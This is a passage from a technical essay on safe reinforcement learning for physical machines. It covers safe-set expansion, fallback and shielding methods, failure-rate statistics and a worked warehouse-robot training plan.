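Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, address this second problem. Their agent starts with an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, because every possible next state is within the limits and has at least one action that is also in the zone. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), works as follows:

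1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. The agent tries everything in that zone, so the model there shrinks to the one result that really occurs.
3. SEE uses the Lipschitz constant to rule out some of the possible results outside the zone.
4. It repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model changes.

For the first step, SEE solves

$$G(x,u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ breaks a limit} \\ \gamma \max_{x'} \min_{u'} G(x',u') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

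where $x'$ ranges over the possible results of action $u$ in state $x$. If the worst case leads to a violation in $n$ steps despite the agent's best efforts, $G$ equals $\gamma^n$. If the agent can always avoid a violation, $G$ is zero and the pair belongs to the zone. A state within the limits where every action has a positive $G$ could therefore be supercritical.

The third step lets the zone grow. Suppose the agent has found that full throttle at a speed of 10 leads to a speed of 12, and that the resulting speed changes by at most 1.5 for each unit of change in the starting speed. Full throttle at 11 must then lead to a speed between 10.5 and 13.5. If the original model allowed anything from 9 to 16 and the speed limit is 15, the new range rules out exceeding the limit on the next step. Full throttle at 11 joins the zone if the agent also has a safe way to continue from every speed in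 that range.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. They call the end point an equilibrium, because a larger zone would require a better model and a better model would require data from a larger zone. Removing every impossible result is NP-hard, so their working version removes only those that a simpler test can detect.

SEE had no violations in tests on three small simulated tasks. It found the entire safe zone for a simple moving mass, 52% of it for a pendulum, and 96% for a vehicle steering around an obstacle. The pendulum result may be due to either the simpler test or a real limit on what the agent could safely explore. The method assumes that there is no random noise and that an episode can start in any state. Its computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The moving mass had 6,355 pairs, and a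 helicopter with 12 continuous state variables would have far more.

### Predicting what the fallback would cost

Two algorithms from ETH Zurich can handle larger problems, but they limit expected cost over an episode instead of ruling out each unsafe state. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on recorded data. It serves as the fallback while the agent learns. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, calculates

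$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t),$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode. $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes its action and the fallback then controls the rest. If $\Phi$ is below the limit $d$, the agent acts. Otherwise the fallback does.

The pessimism comes from adding a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the cost limit is 10, the agent has already incurred 4, and the model predicts 5 more. With an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 11, so the fallback takes over. Once later episodes have reduced the penalty to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the agent may proceed. The set of permitted behaviour therefore grows as the model becomes more certain, without anyone specifying it by hand.

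Koppejan and Whiteson's hybrid switched to its fallback at fixed thresholds, whereas SOOPER predicts how well the fallback would work from the state the action leads to. SOOPER will still switch too late if that prediction is too optimistic.

The agent trains inside its learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the fallback policy would have taken over on the real system, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's return. This rewards the agent for finding safe routes with higher returns than the fallback. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data.

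Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The average shortfall in return per episode also approaches zero. Many earlier methods expanded the safe set first and started earning reward later, so their guarantees covered only the final policy. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, known bounds on how smooth the system is, and a fallback that meets the cost limit under every model the designers consider plausible.

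SOOPER was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and training started from a fallback policy learned in a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER learned to earn about twice the fallback's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. In simulation, it also stayed within the limit on five tasks whose physics differed from the fallback's training conditions.

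The race car experiment is better evidence than most of the simulated results, because the agent improved through its own trials on a physical machine. But the car used an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement is only an approximate measure of uncertainty, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. The method also needs a reset after every episode.

### Requiring safety in every sampled model

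A general penalty for uncertainty can make an agent overcautious. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead draws $M$ different models of the system, all consistent with what the agent knows, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in every one of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f_m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M$$

If at least one sampled model $f_m$ is close to the real system, the policy is also safe on the real system, because the margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. As data arrive, the algorithm corrects the sampled models wherever they contradict the data, so more policies pass the safety check.

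Exploration is also a constraint, which requires each new policy to pass through a minimum total amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this minimum, the agent does no extra exploration. Exploration stops when no safe policy can meet the minimum, because the agent then has little left to learn safely. Under assumptions much like SOOPER's, this happens after a finite number of episodes and leaves the agent with a policy that is near-optimal among those it could safely reach.

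The number of models that the proof requires can be enormous:

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-k(B^2/2 + \varphi)}\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the real system can differ from the initial model, and $\varphi$ rises as the required closeness becomes stricter. With the invented values $B = 2$, $\varphi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one state variable requires 444 models and six require about 32 trillion. The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice.

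In two simulated balancing tasks, the algorithm stayed within its cost limit throughout training, while a version that checked policies only against the average model broke the limit in both. Starting from recorded drives, the full algorithm also kept a real race car within its limit over three training runs. Checking only the average model led to higher costs. The car observed 45 numbers at each step and used an ensemble of neural networks, so these results support checking several models but not the formal guarantee. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a car could touch a tyre and still count as safe.

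### Shields and a shared record of mistakes

Once the agent knows which actions are forbidden, a shield can remove them from its choices. If $S(s,a)$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the shielded policy is

$$\pi_S(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,S(s,a')}.$$

Suppose the agent would choose three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the shield blocks the first. The probabilities of the other two then rise to 60% and 40%. If the shield blocks every action, a default policy takes over.

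Most shields enforce a rule that designers supply in advance. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, present an algorithm, ShieldPPO, for cases where nobody has such a rule. It adds a table to PPO that records the state and action whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, and the shield forbids that combination from then on. Agents in the same environment can share the table, so a mistake by one protects them all. If an environment contains 50 possible fatal mistakes, ten agents with a shared table can make at most 50 of them in total, compared with 500 if each learns alone.

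A table also avoids the forgetting seen in Saunders and colleagues' Pong agents, because further training can't overwrite it. But an agent has to make each mistake once before ShieldPPO can prevent it, so the method suits a fleet that can survive some losses better than a single expensive machine.

Shperberg and colleagues tested ShieldPPO on a grid where lava occasionally covered some squares. Agents lost 1,000 points for stepping into lava and earned 10 for reaching the goal. They couldn't see the lava and received only a signal identifying the layout, so they couldn't apply what they learned about one hazard to another. ShieldPPO was the only algorithm that reliably learned the best policy. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes, but only because they hardly moved. When ten agents shared a table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate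 tables and made fewer mistakes as a group.

The method makes three strong assumptions. States must be discrete, because a helicopter would almost never be in exactly the same continuous state twice. The table must fit in memory. The agent must learn which action was the real mistake, which may have come well before the crash. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding that action by running a simulator backwards, or by having experts investigate as they do after aviation accidents.

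### What can break the guarantees

A wrong assumption about smoothness can lead to dangerous points being certified as safe. In the example with a measured safety of 3 ± 0.5, suppose safety can change by 2 per unit of distance instead of 1. Safety could then be as low as −2.5 at a distance of 2.5 units, and only points within 1.25 units are certain to be safe. Data from inside the safe region may not reveal the error, because safety may change slowly there and fall steeply near the edge.

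Overestimating the rate of change is safe but can end exploration almost immediately. The effect was abrupt when Yang and colleagues varied the assumed rate for their moving mass, whose true rate was 1.73:

| Assumed rate of change | Share of the safe zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

One recommendation is to start with an overestimate and lower it until exploration works, without going below the true value. An engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering the estimate.

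Gaussian-process methods have a similar problem. Their proofs usually need an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how complex the function is under the chosen model. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive this bound from what they normally know about a machine. The proofs for SOOPER and the sampling method both assume such a bound. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a bound that is too low can easily lead to safety violations, while one that is too high can leave the algorithm stuck.

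Fiedler and colleagues reported that every earlier implementation they knew of SafeOpt and its relatives had replaced the proven error bars with a rule of thumb, usually $\beta = 2$. This removed the guarantee, and in numerical experiments the true function could fall well outside the error bars even in fairly easy settings. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers might get from physics or a detailed simulation.

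*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. With either approach, the guarantee depends on assumptions about places the agent has not been. The better approach for a particular machine is the one whose assumptions its engineers can check.

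A wrong model of the system can also invalidate the guarantee. Yang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate model does no harm if its worst prediction is at least as bad as what would really happen. A system that changes is a bigger problem, because the proofs for SafeOpt, CoLSafe-MDP and SEE assume that it stays the same, so these methods never remove a point once they have certified it. If the steering becomes noisier, as in PI-SRL's parking task, they still treat the points they certified earlier as safe.

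All of these methods need a starting region that is known to be safe and large enough to expand from. When Yang and colleagues gave the agent an exact model of the moving mass within 2 units of its resting state, it found the whole safe zone. When the exact model covered only 1 unit, the agent found 0.4% of the zone, and with no exact model it found 0.04%. An existing controller or a set of demonstrations can provide the starting region, but only if it visits enough states to support the first expansion.

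Even when every assumption holds, the agent may be unable to reach the best policy. Suppose a controller is safe at settings from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, crashes the machine in between, and works best at 8. An agent that starts at 2 will never reach 8, because it would first have to certify the unsafe settings between 4 and 6 as safe. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the agent will find the best setting it can safely reach, and the proof in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same restriction. The agent could reach 8 if engineers gave it a second starting point that they already knew to be safe, such as a setting of 7 from another machine's records.

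Sometimes the two regions are joined by a strip that is safe, but by too small a margin for the agent to certify. Reducing the required margin can let the agent cross, but the agent then needs a more accurate model to keep the safety guarantee. Under the bound in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, halving the permitted error at least quadruples the number of episodes.

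## Testing whether the learning was safe enough

Every safety guarantee for a learning agent depends on assumptions, so engineers also have to count the failures that occur during training. They need those counts to decide whether to continue training, which method to prefer and whether to deploy the final policy.

### What to record

For each episode, engineers should write down:

- every failure, with its severity, the step at which it happened and the version of the policy in control;
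- every near miss, with the smallest distance or time that remained;
- every time the fallback policy took over, with the state at that moment and whether the system recovered;
- every teacher intervention, with its start and end;
- the return.

They also need the number of uneventful episodes, because three crashes in 30 flights and three in 30,000 call for different decisions.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends separating recording faults from task failures. An episode can end badly because a camera froze or because the robot dropped a cup, but only the dropped cup is evidence of how the policy behaves. The survey also recommends noting whether the policy or a person was in control, so that nobody credits the policy with a recovery made by a person.

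Near misses provide evidence of danger before an accident happens. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) counted a near miss whenever a simulated truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. One set of 300 runs contained 9 collisions and 10 near misses without a collision, so recording both roughly doubled the number of dangerous events to study.

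How close a run comes to the pass threshold matters, as well as whether it passes. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes one robot run that passed by 0.056 mm and a very similar one that failed by 14.9 mm. Another policy's five failures were all within 4 mm of the threshold, even though the mugs were resting on their plates as instructed each time.

Totals can also hide how harm built up. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with no more than three. For each episode, they divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values separately for each third of training. This measure suits harms that grow with exposure, such as overheating, better than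 crashes, where the first unsafe step ends the episode.

### Comparing failures with return

To measure the harm that a final score leaves out, Tomilin and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is the policy's cost per episode after $t$ steps of training, $d$ is the limit and $T$ is the length of training. Suppose the limit is 25, and a learner's cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 from then on. Its final cost is within the limit, but its average overshoot is $0.2 \times 50/25 = 0.4$, or 40% of the limit.

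The timing of failures affects what to do next. In García and Fernández's hovering experiments, the evolutionary method's crashes all came early, while PI-SRL's came later in learning. Early crashes suggest the learner needs a better starting policy, and late ones give engineers reason to doubt the policy they are about to use.

The Pareto criterion compares failures and return together. One method dominates another if it has no more failures and no less return, and does better on at least one of the two. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier.

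In the parking task, PI-SRL with $\sigma$ at 0.09 dominated the same learner at 0.9, which had more collisions and earned less reward. It also dominated the evolutionary method, which had more collisions and learned more slowly, and therefore earned less reward in total. Comparing only final performance would have missed this difference, because the two methods ended up about equal.

Engineers cannot use this criterion to choose between methods on the frontier. In the hovering task, the evolutionary method earned a slightly higher return than PI-SRL but crashed more often, so neither dominated the other. To choose between such methods, engineers set a limit on harm, discard every method that exceeds it, and take the one with the highest return among the rest.

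It also helps to compare the extra reward with the number of failures. The parking teacher averaged 4.75 points per trial, or 2,375 over 500 trials. At $\sigma = 0.09$ the learner earned 3,053 points and had 78.8 collisions, so it gained about 9 points over the teacher per collision, which is less than the maximum of 10 for parking the car once.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on every run, independently of the other runs. Its chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

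$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even after 300 runs without a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as 1%, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 crash-free runs. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which screens robot policies before deployment, requires a policy to meet five criteria, including zero collisions and at most 3% dropped objects. The collision criterion is stricter when the policy is tested on more runs.

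Short tests often miss serious problems. A policy that crashes on 1% of runs has an 82% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. Long tests that allow no failures can reject policies that are safe enough. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 runs, a policy that fails once in 10,000 is ten times safer than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs.

Extending a test because a failure occurred makes an unsafe policy more likely to pass. One failure in about 4,740 runs also gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, if the engineers planned that number of runs from the start. If they instead plan 3,000 runs and extend the test to 4,740 only after a failure, they can approve the policy after either no failures in 3,000 runs or one in 4,740. A policy with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead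 of 5%.

Choosing the best of several candidates creates a similar bias, so the chosen policy needs a new test. If ten policies each crash on 1% of runs and each gets 100 test runs, there is a 99% chance that at least one will finish testing without a crash.

The bound also assumes that runs are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that jobs within one run depend on what earlier jobs left behind, and recommends treating the whole run as the unit. For example, a box dropped in an aisle could cause several later collisions. If a robot completes 300 jobs over ten shifts without a failure, the cautious approach is to count ten failure-free shifts rather than 300 failure-free jobs. With only ten shifts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% of shifts.

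Learning has the same problem, because the policy changes from flight to flight and each version depends on the last. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of learning runs include a crash, engineers would need 59 complete runs without one. Few teams could do that many on real machines, so evidence about the safety of the learning process comes mostly from simulators.

### Telling two methods apart

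Two fallbacks for the same helicopter controller were each run 300 times. One crashed three times and the other never crashed, but this difference could easily be chance. If the two were equally safe, each crash would be about equally likely to have happened with either one, and all three would happen with the same fallback about a quarter of the time. The two-sided $p$-value is therefore about 0.25. If one fallback never crashed, the other would have to crash at least six times for the $p$-value to fall below 0.05.

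Using only a few training runs can also understate uncertainty. On two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, the margin of error was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results.

Graded scores can reveal a difference between policies in fewer trials than pass-or-fail results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail results and 18 with a continuous score. But a graded score can't replace a count of crashes, because a policy's average score can improve while rare crashes become more frequent.

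A sequential test lets engineers check the results after every trial without raising the error rate. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) present one in *Beyond Binary Success*, noting that tests of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials. It works as follows:

1. The engineers choose an acceptable chance of a false result, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. The evidence score starts at 1.
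2. They run both policies and give each a score between 0 and 1.
3. They multiply the evidence by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$, where $r_1$ is the new policy's score and $r_0$ the old one's. The weight $\xi$, between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials.
4. If the evidence reaches $1/0.05 = 20$, they conclude that the new policy has the higher average score. Otherwise they continue until they reach the maximum.

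If the new policy is no better, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it scores 0.4 higher in every pair of runs and $\xi$ is 0.5, the evidence grows by a fifth with each pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials.

### When conditions change

A test without collisions bounds the collision rate only under the conditions tested. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 trips on dry floors without a collision. In use, 1% of its trips are on wet floors, where it collides 20% of the time. Its true rate is then at least $0.01 \times 0.2$, or two collisions per 1,000 trips, which is twice the test's bound of one per 1,000. More collision-free trips on dry floors would lower the bound, but it still wouldn't account for wet floors.

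The solution is to sample whatever varies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of different objects tested, not the number of runs. A policy that keeps learning after the test also changes, so its earlier results gradually stop applying.

### Simulating rare failures

Reliable policies fail too rarely for ordinary simulation to be efficient. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, started with a simulated walking robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, or once in 2,800. To see more failures, engineers can make dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulator and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling:

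$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $P(x_i)$ is the real probability of that run's conditions, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the simulator.

Suppose a robot's wheels slip on one trip in 1,000. Engineers simulate 1,000 trips and make the wheels slip on half of them. Fifty of those 500 trips end in a collision, and no other trips do. To correct for the extra slips, the engineers give each slipping trip a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimated collision rate is $50 \times 0.002/1000$, or one in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 trips would have a 90% chance of showing no collisions.

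Warner and colleagues tested a commercial self-driving truck planner with two search methods. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary simulated runs in which another vehicle cut in front and the truck's sensors misread that vehicle's position. An adversarial learner that chose the sensor errors caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, though it tended to repeat one pattern. A model that learned to generate dangerous but more plausible errors caused 9 collisions in 300 runs. Braking could not have prevented four of these, so only the other five pointed to faults in the planner.

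Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash on a road. The researchers used search methods designed to choose bad errors, and they took the range of errors from an assumed safety specification, not from measurements of a real sensor. Even a weighted estimate depends on accurate probabilities. If the wheels actually slip on one trip in 100, the robot's collision rate is ten times the estimate.

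A policy that works in simulation may also fail in the real world. *Physical AI* describes a policy for opening cabinets that succeeded in every trial in an exact digital copy of the scene but in only 25% of real trials. Rare-event simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at proving their absence, so it can supplement the 3,000 real trips but can't replace them.

He and colleagues ran 50 real trials with a robot arm, but weighting them unequally made them about as informative as 12 ordinary trials. They warn that deliberately seeking failures can cause more collisions, and that their results are not a safety certification.

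### The order of the tests

Each test should make the next one less dangerous, so engineers should start with the protection and leave the hardest conditions until last.

1. **The fallback from bad starting states.** Engineers start the system fast, tilted, heavily loaded or close to an obstacle, and let the fallback take over. They make the starts worse until it fails, in a simulator if failure would be destructive. This maps the states from which it can recover.
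2. **The danger detector.** It has to raise the alarm while the fallback can still recover. In Warner and colleagues' simulations, the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. An alarm that waited until braking could no longer help would have come 0.23 seconds before. Engineers also need enough dangerous cases: catching 59 out of 59 shows a miss rate below 5%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) had only 12 to 14 successful real-robot runs for calibration, too few to certify a detection rate and a false-alarm rate together.
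3. **The policy without its teacher.** A learner that a teacher has always rescued may crash often when left alone. The detector and fallback stay on if they will also be on in use. The teacher stays within reach but steps in only to prevent imminent harm, and engineers count each intervention as a failure.
4. **Changed conditions.** Engineers add delay, sensor noise, wear and unusual loads, one at a time and then together. Noisier steering alone was enough to make PI-SRL's car collide in the parking task.

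A policy that engineers repair after a failed test is a new policy, so they have to start its count again from zero.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the engineers already have.

| Available | Method | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator, or machines cheap enough to lose | Population search or ordinary reinforcement learning | Whether its predictions match real trials |
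| Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning or apprenticeship learning | Whether they suit the learner's sensors and body, and include failures |
| A teacher who can act in time | Asking for help, blocking or takeover | Reaction time and how many requests the teacher can handle |
| A safe but mediocre controller | Small changes to its actions, with the controller as fallback | Which states it can recover from |
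| A safe starting region and a measurable margin of safety | Safe-set expansion | How fast safety can change near the edge |
| None of these | No learning on the real system | Whether any of the above is obtainable |

Most projects can combine methods from several rows, for example by cloning demonstrations, improving the cloned policy in a simulator, and finishing training on the real machine under a teacher's supervision.

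### A worked plan for a warehouse robot

This plan is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. A company wants a robot to learn to carry boxes between shelves faster. The company has a slow but safe controller, a simulator, recordings of 200 trips that people drove using the robot's cameras, and an operator who can supervise for two weeks. The company can also close one aisle to people.

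The company first sets its harm budget:

| Harm | Limit during learning | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person | None, with people kept out of the aisle | None, with a separate protective stop |
| Shelf collision | Two, at low speed | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips |
| Dropped box | 20 | Fewer than 1 in 100 trips |

The work then goes as follows:

1. **Simulator.** Engineers clone the recorded trips and improve the clone while varying floor grip, load and control delay. They also search for rare collisions. The policy leaves the simulator only when its weighted collision rate is below 1 in 10,000.
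2. **Protection.** The fallback brakes and hands over to the slow controller. Engineers test it with foam shelves from 60 bad starts, including top speed with the heaviest load. They then stage 60 dangerous approaches in which the detector must trigger the fallback by itself. If all 60 end without contact, fewer than 5% of such approaches should end in a collision.
3. **Learning in the closed aisle.** The learner makes small changes to the cloned policy, and the slow controller takes over in unfamiliar states. The operator holds a stop button.
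4. **Cornering speed.** This setting has a safe starting value and a margin that the robot can measure, so engineers use safe-set expansion. At 0.5 m/s the robot clears the shelf by 30 ± 3 cm. The required clearance is 10 cm, and each extra 0.1 m/s costs at most 10 cm. The robot can therefore try speeds up to 0.67 m/s, measure again and extend the range.

The company writes down its stopping rules before learning starts:

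- Stop immediately if a person enters the aisle.
- Pause after the first shelf collision until engineers find the cause, and end learning after the second.
- Pause after 20 fallback activations. If 5% of them fail, 20 bring one collision on average.
- End learning after the 20th dropped box.
- Pause if the operator intervenes more often in the second week than in the first.
- End learning when the return has not improved for 500 trips, because further trips add risk without any benefit.

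Engineers then freeze the policy and run the acceptance test, which consists of 3,000 trips over 15 days, with two shifts a day. The trips include damp floors, heavy loads and worn wheels at least as often as expected in use. The operator steps in only to prevent a collision, and each intervention counts as a collision. To pass, the policy must have no collisions and drop at most 20 boxes, since 20 drops in 3,000 trips are compatible with a true drop rate of up to 0.97%. After a single collision, the policy goes back to the simulator, even though about one in four policies with a true collision rate of 1 in 10,000 trips would fail this way.

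If collisions cluster within shifts, 30 shifts without a collision show only that fewer than about 10% of shifts have one. The company therefore starts with one robot and keeps counting collisions. Engineers also can't conclude from 3,000 collision-free trips that injuries are rare enough, so the protective stop has to work whatever the learned policy does. If the company changes the wheels, the floor or the policy, engineers repeat the relevant tests before they rely on the old count.
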